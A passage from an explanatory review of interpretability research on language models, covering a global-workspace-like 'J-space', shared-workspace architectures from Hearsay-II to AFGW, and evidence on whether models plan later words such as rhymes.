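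Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The researchers describe the division as between automatic and flexible processing, but it isn't clean. Exam questions and trivia both test factual knowledge, for example, and only the trivia scores collapsed. The researchers also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, in a language model, as independent of the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, and the only open question would be which tasks are automatic. The researchers say they can't yet predict this for a new task.

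The model's performance on school-level maths problems held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering immediately has to hold its intermediate results internally until it uses them. If it first writes "4 + 17 = 21", every later forward pass can read the number as input. This explanation fits the other results, but writing more also gives the model more forward passes, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

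### How steps come in order within one pass

Some calculations go through several stages before the model writes anything. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and the lens showed the intermediate results, 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appeared in the first third of the layers. The number 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

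The researchers then changed each number at one layer at a time. Changing 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through the model's layers, changing 42 around 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. Once the layers that double 21 have run, changing it is probably too late to affect the answer. The order of the layers ensures that a result appears only after the results it depends on, so the model needs no separate scheduler.

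Swaps on the same problem in Sonnet 4.5 showed that each intermediate result feeds into a particular next step. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the model's top answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" gave 70 as well, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space and only its result appears there.

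The same concept can also have different effects at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France without naming it, and the model had to name either that country or one the sentence was *not* describing. Removing the "France" concept between 38% and 54% of the way through the model hardly affected its ability to name France when it was supposed to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the concept between 75% and 92% of the way through made "France" less likely in both tasks. The model seems to use the early representation to check which country to avoid and the late one to say the word.

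### How the model settles on one interpretation

The J-space works like a workspace in the layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they mainly predict the next token. Dehaene and Naccache pointed out that an early draft of the research had not shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that their theory predicts. They suggested presenting a stimulus at graded strengths to see whether the J-space switches on at a threshold.

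Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment of this kind. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and replaced the starting vector of the country name that followed with a mixture of two countries' vectors:

$$e=(1-\alpha)\,e_B+\alpha\,e_A$$

With $\alpha=0$, the input is purely country B, and with $\alpha=1$ it is purely country A. At each layer, they measured where the model's vector $h_\alpha$ lay on the line between the two pure cases:

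$$s=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}$$

In the early layers, *s* rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a half-and-half input produced something close to an average. From about 38% of the way through the model, *s* stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each. Even when the researchers made the mixture as ambiguous as possible, the middle layers favoured one country in most cases, and which one varied from sentence to sentence.

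The rest of the model's representation also settled on one country, although less sharply and somewhat later than the J-space. Still, measuring *s* does not involve the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at this depth. Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the J-space quickly moves to an all-or-nothing representation in these results. But in their theory, entry into the workspace also depends on whether other content already fills it, and choosing between two versions of the same word doesn't test that.

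The model can also select between two strategies. In one prompt, researchers told it that it had previously chosen A and that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, and to reply with one letter. Although the prompt named both strategies, the lens strongly showed only the one that suited the outcome. Swapping the two strategies' representations reversed the model's choice, whether it had been to repeat or to switch.

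A question can also determine which information enters the J-space. When the model predicted the next word of a passage where an adjective was due, it chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. When it was asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared there at three positions in the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues think some form of attention must control what enters, but they have not identified the mechanism.

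### How much fits

The capacity of the J-space depends on what one counts, and figures for different things are easy to confuse.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors active at one position in one layer | About 25 |
| Share of the activation's variance explained by those vectors | At most 10% |
| Unrelated list words present, counting all workspace layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words present in a single layer | 1 or 2 |

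For the first figure, the researchers added J-lens vectors one by one to a reconstruction of the residual stream until another vector helped no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was around 25 across the workspace layers. The share of variance measures a component's size, not its importance. The swaps showed that a small component can have most of the effect on an answer.

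Dehaene and Naccache noted that 25 concepts would be far more than the three or four items that human working memory usually holds, but they suspected that many of the vectors were redundant. The researchers' later experiments with lists support this. After the model had read only "shark", the J-space contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". When the model read lists of 80 related words, nearly all the words appeared in the J-space within the first few items, before the model had read most of them. The researchers concluded that the model was representing the category through many of its members rather than remembering each word.

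The last two figures come from tests with lists of unrelated words, in which a word counted as present if it was among the lens's top 25. About six of the words the model had read so far were present in at least one workspace layer, and that number stayed about the same as the list grew. In a single layer, 79% of the way through the model, only one or two were present. The J-space can therefore hold more words in total by keeping different ones in different layers.

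New topics also push out old ones. When the model read eight animals followed by colours, colour words dominated the J-space after the first colour. When the list stayed within a single category, words remained long after the model had read them, so they did not simply fade with time. This is some evidence that concepts compete for space, and tests in which the model held a concept in mind while doing arithmetic provide more. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that capacity is limited, but that it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those of humans.

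A model can still retrieve a word that has left the J-space, because its attention heads can access what earlier layers computed at any previous position. The limit applies only to what is active at one point in the text.

### What the lens misses

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly represent a concept that takes several tokens to write. It showed "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers extended it by averaging the model's activations just before a given word was due and comparing them with the averages for other words. When they used this extension, the template lens, to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers instead of the steps that lead to it.

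Even with a larger vocabulary, a list of active words doesn't show how the words relate. The list would be "dog", "cat" and "chase" whichever animal did the chasing. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise the contents of the J-space in ways the lens can't detect, for example by assigning roles to concepts. They also can't make sense of some of the lens's readings, and they can't tell whether the first third of the model has no J-space content or the lens fails there because those layers are too far from the output.

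Most of the evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. Anthropic has released code for the method, and a demonstration on open models is available on the website Neuronpedia. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. His response is among those Anthropic invited for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

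Dehaene and Naccache also describe differences between brains and transformers that better measurements would not remove. In the brain, loops between regions keep information active in the workspace, whereas a transformer's forward pass has no loops. They see two partial substitutes for these loops. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, as in the arithmetic example, and the model can write a token and read it back. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar argument but point out that the second route is narrow, since a thought that needs more steps than one pass allows has to continue through written tokens.

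The other difference is that the neuronal theory expects dedicated workspace cells with long connections across the brain, while the J-space has no units of its own. It consists of directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else. Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that the processing outside the J-space divides into separate specialised modules, as the theory describes. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that many parts of the model read and write in a shared format.

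## Networks built around a shared workspace

Engineers have built systems around a shared workspace since the 1970s, though nobody designed Claude to have one. The designer of such a system decides which components can write to the workspace and which can read it, so it is easier to find out whether the components use it to coordinate.

### The blackboard in Hearsay-II

Hearsay-II was a speech-understanding program from Carnegie Mellon University. According to Erman and Lesser's *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, its predecessor from 1971–72 had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

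Speech is ambiguous at every level. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, gives the example of a listener who can't tell whether a speaker said "till" or "tell", and then "rings" or "brings". These two ambiguities allow four phrases, such as "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings", and every further word with two readings doubles the number.

Hearsay-II divided the work among 13 independent programs, called knowledge sources. One cut the sound into segments, another proposed syllables, another proposed words, and others parsed phrases or predicted missing words. They communicated only through a common database, the blackboard, where they wrote hypotheses, each with a time interval and a credibility rating. Each knowledge source had a condition and an action. For example, when a new syllable appeared on the blackboard, it met the condition of the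 program that turned syllables into words, and that program's action joined a queue.

Two hypotheses competed if they were incompatible readings of the same stretch of sound. A hypothesis became more credible if it fitted its neighbours, such as when a likely noun followed a likely adjective.

The queue soon held far more actions than the computer could run, since the word program alone typically proposed about 50 words for each syllable. The blackboard only made results visible to every program, so a scheduler set the order of work. It estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the one with the highest priority. If a leading hypothesis did not soon become part of a larger one, the scheduler reappraised it. The system stopped when it had a complete sentence with a high enough rating or ran out of resources, and it used the ratings to choose its result.

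### Learned modules with a few shared slots

Programmers had to decide what a hypothesis looked like and which program responded to it. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues had the network learn both during training. Their modules were either the positions of a transformer or small networks running in parallel. Such modules normally exchange information in pairs, through attention. Goyal and colleagues replaced this with a workspace of a few slots, each holding one vector.

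At every step the modules first write to the slots. Slot *j* scores all the modules, applies softmax to the scores, and takes in a weighted mixture of what the modules offer:

$$m_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the vector that module *k* offers and $w_{jk}$ is its weight. The weights for a slot sum to 1, so one module can gain influence over it only at the expense of the others. In a stricter version, only a fixed number of modules with the highest scores can write at all. Then every module reads from all the slots and adds the result to its own state:

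$$h_k\leftarrow h_k+\sum_j s_{kj}\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the content of slot *j* in readable form and $s_{kj}$ is the weight module *k* gives it. This also saves computation. A hundred modules that communicate in pairs need 10,000 comparisons per step, while a hundred modules with five slots need 500 to write and 500 to read.

The researchers expected a small workspace to force the modules to coordinate, because only the information most relevant to the task should get through. The modules also have to learn a common format, since they all read the same slots. In a car, for example, a danger signal must be able to override normal driving whether it comes from a module that processes sound or one that processes images.

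The clearest evidence comes from a task of predicting the paths of bouncing balls. The researchers varied the number of slots and measured both the prediction error and how well the model distinguished the balls internally.

| Workspace | Separation of the balls (1 is perfect) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 | 0.035 |
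| 8 slots | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the drop in performance at ten slots as support for limited capacity. But compared with having no workspace, two slots performed worse and ten barely better, so the benefit depends on choosing the right size, which probably varies with the task.

Results on other tasks were more modest. In a video task that required tracking an object sometimes covered by others, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.3%, a difference about as large as the reported margins of error. When models learned one Atari game and then another, those with a workspace typically scored 13% higher on the first game and 11% higher on the second.

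### One round in AFGW

Better scores show that a workspace can help, but not what the modules do with the messages they receive. He and Wu (2026) studied this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* by building a language model called AFGW. It has 6.9 million parameters (learned numbers), less than a thousandth as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Each input describes a small world of four objects, four people and four places. Some records state who holds what ("The holder of football is Jeff") and others state where people are ("Jeff is in the room"). Of AFGW's four modules, the holder reader has access only to the first kind of record, the location reader only to the second, and the other two to neither. Answering "Where is the football?" therefore requires information from both readers. The type of question determines which module answers, in this case the location reader.

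For every token it writes, AFGW runs four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. **Query.** Each reader computes a query from its private state, the question, the answer so far and the current broadcast.
2. **Read.** It retrieves a weighted mixture of the records that match the query and updates its private state.
3. **Packet.** Every module writes a vector, called a packet. A reader's packet contains what it has just retrieved.
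4. **Competition.** A softmax assigns weights to the four packets and to an empty fifth option.
5. **Broadcast.** The weighted sum of the packets goes to all the modules, and the readers use it in their next queries.

In symbols, the broadcast for the next round is

$$b^{r+1}=\sum_e \pi_e^r\,p_e^r$$

where $p_e^r$ is the packet of module *e* in round *r* and $\pi_e^r$ is its weight.

For the football question, the holder reader can look up "football" immediately and find Jeff. The location reader cannot identify the relevant person until it receives a message. The model computes the answer from the location reader's final state and last read, along with the question and any words already written. The workspace has no direct connection to the output, so a message can affect the answer only by changing the location reader's final state or last read.

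### Room, kitchen or hospital

He and Wu trained AFGW only on the words of the final answers, so they did not know in advance what the messages would contain. The holder reader might send "Jeff", leaving the location reader to look up where Jeff is, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the message might already contain "room", and the location reader would only pass it on, which they call relay.

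Accuracy can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because both give the answer "room". Ablation can't either, because both fail without the channel. Replacing the message with one from another input is a standard technique, but it usually leaves the question open too. Suppose that in the original input Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, called the donor, Bill is in the hospital with the football. After the donor's message replaces the original one, the answer would be "hospital" whether the message relays that answer or the location reader looks up Bill in the original input.

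The solution is to choose a donor in which Bill is in the kitchen.

| Test | If the message is relayed | If it is recombined |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | room | room |
| Workspace off | fails | fails |
| Message from a donor with Bill in the hospital | hospital | hospital |
| Message from a donor with Bill in the kitchen | kitchen | hospital |

If the location reader doesn't use the message, the answer stays "room". If the answer changes to "kitchen", which is the donor's own answer, the message carried a finished answer. "Hospital" is wrong for both inputs. The model can reach it only by combining the donor's fact that Bill has the football with the original fact that Bill is in the hospital, so He and Wu call it the hybrid answer.

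The test was first checked on four small networks, each with a design that allowed only relay or only recombination. It identified the right one in all 1,024 cases for each network.

### Messages as lookup keys

The four main AFGW models correctly answered 98% of the questions that needed both kinds of record. Turning off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 points, but lowered accuracy on questions that needed only one kind by at most 2.3 points. Without the workspace, the models got 21–27% of the two-record questions right, less than the 46–53% they could have scored by making the best possible guesses from the answering module's own records. Training had therefore made them more dependent on the workspace than the design required.

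Transplanting a single packet produced the hybrid answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without a transplant. With the transplant, the donor's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%.

A message could affect the output by changing the location reader's query or by directly changing its private state. To find out which, He and Wu left the transplanted message in place but restored the original queries for the last read. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original message and inserted only the queries that the transplant had caused, they reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. So the message affects the output by determining whose record the location reader retrieves. When another donor gave the football to a third person, Cara, the changed queries alone produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases.

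A broadcast should also be useful to several modules at once. One variant had three answering modules, which covered people's locations, colours and access rights. Transplanting a single packet made all three each give its own hybrid answer in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant. The experiment that replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude was similar, in that one edit changed the answers to several different questions.

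### Models that relay or ignore their messages

In the main design, the holder reader has no location records, so it can't easily compute a finished answer to send. He and Wu therefore trained four models in which the holder reader could read both kinds of record. These models still gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases, which is stronger evidence that training favours recombination here.

But it doesn't always. He and Wu trained another model of this kind while scrambling the location reader's records, so that only the holder reader could work out the answer. A control model had the same design and training, but with the records intact. When tested on intact records, both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. On another 512 questions, the standard transplant changed every answer to the donor's in both models. With the kitchen type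 of donor, the first model always gave the donor's answer, while the control always gave the hybrid.

Scrambling the records in only a quarter of the relevant training examples was enough to produce relaying. Four new models trained this way each relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases.

Other models hardly used their broadcast. In two of them, one module could read all the records, and the output had a direct connection to the workspace. Both models answered every test question correctly, including the half that needed two facts. Cutting off everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and substituting a donor's message changed no answers. The module that read all the records was doing both lookups itself. Cutting the direct connection to the output made 405 answers wrong, so the workspace helped produce the output but didn't coordinate the modules.

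Ablation can also make a workspace look less important than it is. He and Wu gave two models a second connection between the readers and switched the workspace off for half of their training examples. Setting the broadcast to zero then made only 22 and 6 of 512 answers wrong. Yet transplanting a packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models still used the workspace when it was on, although they had learned to manage without it.

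The competition between packets mattered less than global workspace theory might suggest. Models with fixed, equal weights were about as accurate as the main models and gave the hybrid answer just as often when the researchers transplanted the packets from the first three rounds together. Learned weights mainly concentrated the information in one packet. This result may not hold for competition in general, because on these questions only one module has anything the answering module needs. The tests also worked on a slot-based workspace modelled on Goyal and colleagues' design, where the same three-round transplant gave the hybrid answer in 432 and 416 of 512 cases.

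### From 6.9 million parameters to billions

AFGW shows that modules can learn to combine their knowledge through a workspace when training rewards only the final answer. Its variants show that a network's design doesn't determine whether this happens. So finding a shared store in a large model, or showing that the model's answers depend on that store, doesn't establish what the components do with the contents.

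AFGW can't show how often large models recombine, relay or ignore messages. It answers questions built from fixed templates about a handful of records, and its modules communicate through one channel. In a large transformer, the same information may reach a component by several routes, and researchers first have to find out which components send a message and which use it.

He and Wu tried their test on one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at a point where they knew the message's location. The model first named an object's owner, then received a table of names and locker codes and had to give that person's code. Replacing the internal representation of the name with one from another input raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The transplant changed 72 answers. In 70 of them, restoring the model's original attention to the table undid the change, and inserting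 only the altered attention reproduced it. So the lookup mechanism exists in an ordinary transformer too, although the transplant worked much less often than in AFGW. The J-space is harder to test because the components that read from it are mostly unknown. He and Wu call such representations the natural next target.

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the search for workspace-like representations to models that process both images and text. They adapted the Jacobian lens to read concepts from both the part of the model that processes images and the part that writes the answer. Image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, so when averaging for the answer-writing part, they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight. Editing these concepts could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning. In a model they followed through training,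 concepts became readable early, but the model reliably selected the ones relevant to a question only later. A model may therefore develop a common format for concepts before it can control which of them it uses.

### A workspace made of text

Developers can also add a workspace to a pretrained model without changing its weights. In *MIRROR* (Hsing, 2025), the workspace is a written summary. After each reply in a conversation, the model writes notes on the user's goals, its own reasoning and facts to remember. A separate call to the model, without access to the full conversation, combines these notes with the previous summary into a new one of at most 3,000 tokens. The model then reads this summary before its next reply.

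Hsing tested seven models on 337 conversations in which the model had to keep accounting for a user's safety needs despite distractions. In one example, a user mentions trauma related to avalanches, talks about other things, and then asks about a backcountry skiing trip. The average success rate rose from 69% to 84%.

Most of that gain seems to come from the summary. With the summary step but no separate notes, the seven models averaged about 81%. In six models, the full system scored 1 to 8 points higher than the better of its two parts alone, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower with the full system (82%) than with the summary step alone (87%). Hsing expected the gains to grow with the number of competing demands. The largest average improvement, 41% relative to the baseline, came in the scenario with the most interference, but the smallest, 16%, came in one that Hsing also classed as high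 load.

The notes only loosely resemble the output of parallel specialists, because the model writes all three kinds in a single call. The results fit the idea that integrating information in one place helps, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a model is less likely to overlook an important fact if it has just read a reminder of it.

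## How a plan for later words forms and steers earlier ones

A language model can fit later words to earlier ones because it reads everything it has already written. It is harder to explain how it fits earlier words to later ones. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", for example, the model has to write "an" before "accountant", although "an" is correct only because of the word that follows. Yet each forward pass yields a single token, and ordinary training rewards the model only for predicting that token.

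Part of the answer is that the best prediction for the next word depends on what could come after it. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, express the probability of the next token *x* as an average over complete continuations *s*:

$$P(x\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s P(x\mid s)\,P(s\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose the sentence continues with "an accountant" 70% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 20% and "an auditor" 10%. The model should then give "an" a probability of 80%. It could arrive at that number by planning, which means representing "accountant" internally and deriving "an" from it. It could also do so without a plan, if it has learned that "an" often follows text about financial records but doesn't represent any particular job.

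### Two conditions for a latent plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for a latent plan. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or concept.

A model's representation of a later word can help produce that word without affecting the words before it. While reading "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably doesn't help produce "is".

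Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like the one about financial records. To find plans, they used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's feed-forward layers. A transcoder splits a layer's output into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they strengthened other features that make the model more likely to output "an".

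The researchers then switched off these planning features in sentences the models had completed correctly, and made them five times stronger in sentences the models had got wrong. Where "an" was correct, switching the features off made it less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely. Strengthening random features did not help. Neither change to the planning features had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default and need a plan only to write "an".

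To check whether the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the changes. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the planning features now did harm as often as good, so much of the influence must pass through the features that promote "an".

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. That is less plausible for another task, which begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to write "is" because the number after it will be 1, and the planning features worked there too. A Spanish task, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la", was less successful.

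All five models usually got "a" right, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, and the two smallest never wrote it. In the dog task, smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog", so arithmetic was not the obstacle. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

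### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

"Accountant" is only two tokens away when the model writes "an". A rhyming couplet is a harder test because the rhyme comes at the end of a whole line. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

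The Anthropic researchers also inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, and the model used it in 70% of them. The intervention worked only at the line break, just before the second line. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning ahead, or the method may have missed the features.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a more recent example. Its Jacobian lens shows words a model is poised to output. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model, the line's ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap changed "coming", a word before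 the rhyme, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It does not show how often models plan this way.

### Information a model has but doesn't use

Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a later word from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about that word. But the model may not use this information, so researchers also need to change the vectors and see whether the output changes.

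*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two methods on couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, and their accuracy there, compared with later positions, was highest in each family's largest models. Activation patching, which replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

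In Gemma's early layers, the rhyme depended on the vector at the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, it began to depend on the vector at the line break instead. Replacing that vector with the one from another couplet produced the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although the researchers used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads copied from the last word produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples.

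In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect, even though probes could read the rhyme there. These models kept using the last word of the first line. A probe can succeed in such a model because attention has copied the rhyme's sound to the line break, where no later computation uses it. Since the Llama model is more than twice the size of the Gemma model, scale alone doesn't determine which models use a rhyme stored at the line break.

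A model can write a rhyming line largely without carrying a plan through it if it can look back at the rhyme word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models work roughly this way. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end became active and directed attention back to "stayed". This made the "-ayed" sound available for choosing the last word, and the model finished with "where the shadows laid".

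To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and inserted another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which met the forward condition. To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the inserted rhyme, then had the model finish both kinds while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the earlier words in the lines written with the inserted rhyme apparently did nothing to prepare for it.

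The exceptions were short phrases. In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word became active shortly before the model wrote that word. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while models continued simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, and the larger models did so more often.

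Whether an effect shows planning depends on its position as well as its size. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) replaced one rhyme with another in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, the intervention raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but only when applied at one position. This resembled the result for Claude, and the first version of the paper called the position the planning site. A revised version explains that it was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and that intervening at the line break had no effect. This is not planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because the intervention changes the very next word.

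### How far ahead plans reach

In ordinary text, signs of later words fade quickly with distance. Ma and Rui trained probes on continuations of text from a large general collection, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. Probes did far better in the couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens from the line break on average. Models therefore seem to represent distant words mainly when the text requires it.

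Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed the models' internal vectors into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code for everything computed from the prompt, *A*, and the code for the model's state just before it writes a later token, *B*:

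$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is zero if knowing *A* doesn't help predict *B*, and grows as *A* makes *B* more predictable. The compression discards detail, so only comparisons within a task are meaningful.

One task was to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, where each word depends mostly on its neighbours. Mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points, and the model had to write a route from start to goal. Information about later steps stayed relatively high in this task. On short routes, the prompt's code even contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The models may have worked backwards from the goal, which is often easier because the last point before the goal must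 connect to it.

The network puzzles also provide evidence on whether models represent alternatives. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy route, which shared no intermediate points. In puzzles that a model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information its computation from the prompt contained about the correct route it did not write. On short routes, the computation contained 7.6 times as much information about that route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model solved 60% of the puzzles, compared with 92% on short routes. Training models to predict several upcoming tokens made no consistent difference.

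These models apparently distinguish an unused correct route from a wrong one before they write anything. They may not compare the two correct routes and pick the better one, because the same result would appear if a model merely marked every point from which it can reach the goal. Mutual information, like a probe, also can't show that the model uses what it represents.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, a reason why models might plan so little. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct token, whatever it predicted. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" before predicting "accountant", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. A model that trains on its own output, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes, so planning may help it more.

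### Planning or improvising

A model can also write a good line by improvising, choosing each word from the text so far without representing the ending. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that would rule out improvisation. They counted a feature as a plan only if it promoted a later word. Suppressing the feature also had to remove that word from the output, change the next token, and change at least one token between the two.

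The researchers gave the couplet about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller than the models that had shown signs of planning at the line break. It completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria for planning. Some features responded to the sound of "grab it" and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to". These features combined to favour "habit" only when the model reached the last word, so a good rhyme alone doesn't show that a model planned it.

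The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, with no clear rule for when it did either. In one planned case, the model had to write the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. As it opened the first bracket, a feature already promoted the "2" that it needed several tokens later. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different, incorrect program.

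The other 36 tasks fitted neither label. In some, the later word already appeared in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it. In others, suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense, which could happen whether or not the feature was part of a plan.

Improvisation may explain other behaviour that looks planned. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write out reasoning that leads to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats this as evidence of implicit planning, arguing that the model must be considering the answer before it writes the justification. But the model can reread the hint in the prompt at every step, just as the Qwen models looked back at the rhyme word. To show planning, researchers would have to change the model's representation of the answer and find that the reasoning changes with it.

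Failing to find a plan is weaker evidence than finding one, because transcoders and similar tools capture only part of what a model computes. Nainani and colleagues also looked for features that promote a specific word, so their test could miss a plan for the general shape of a sentence.

### From several candidates to one

At the line break in the carrot poem, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit". Such candidates can compete inside the network, just as components compete over the next word. Nainani and colleagues found a clear case in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On the formula task, the model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

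The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the instruction-tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. One task it failed was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model planned to sort the digits first, while the base model aimed for a function called "max" and never sorted them. The base model had no correct plan here, so suppressing a competing plan would not have helped. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan.

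A candidate word can also appear and then fade before it has any effect. In Jacopin's experiments, rhyming words became readable at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and remained so until the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers and rhymed unreliably, they appeared in layers 11 to 14 and were gone by the last layer. Jacopin suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to settle on a rhyme, but the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth.

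The choice becomes much harder to reverse once the model writes a word. In the earlier example, the candidates were "accountant" at 70%, "bookkeeper" at 20% and "auditor" at 10%. After the software has drawn a token *x*, the probability of each continuation becomes

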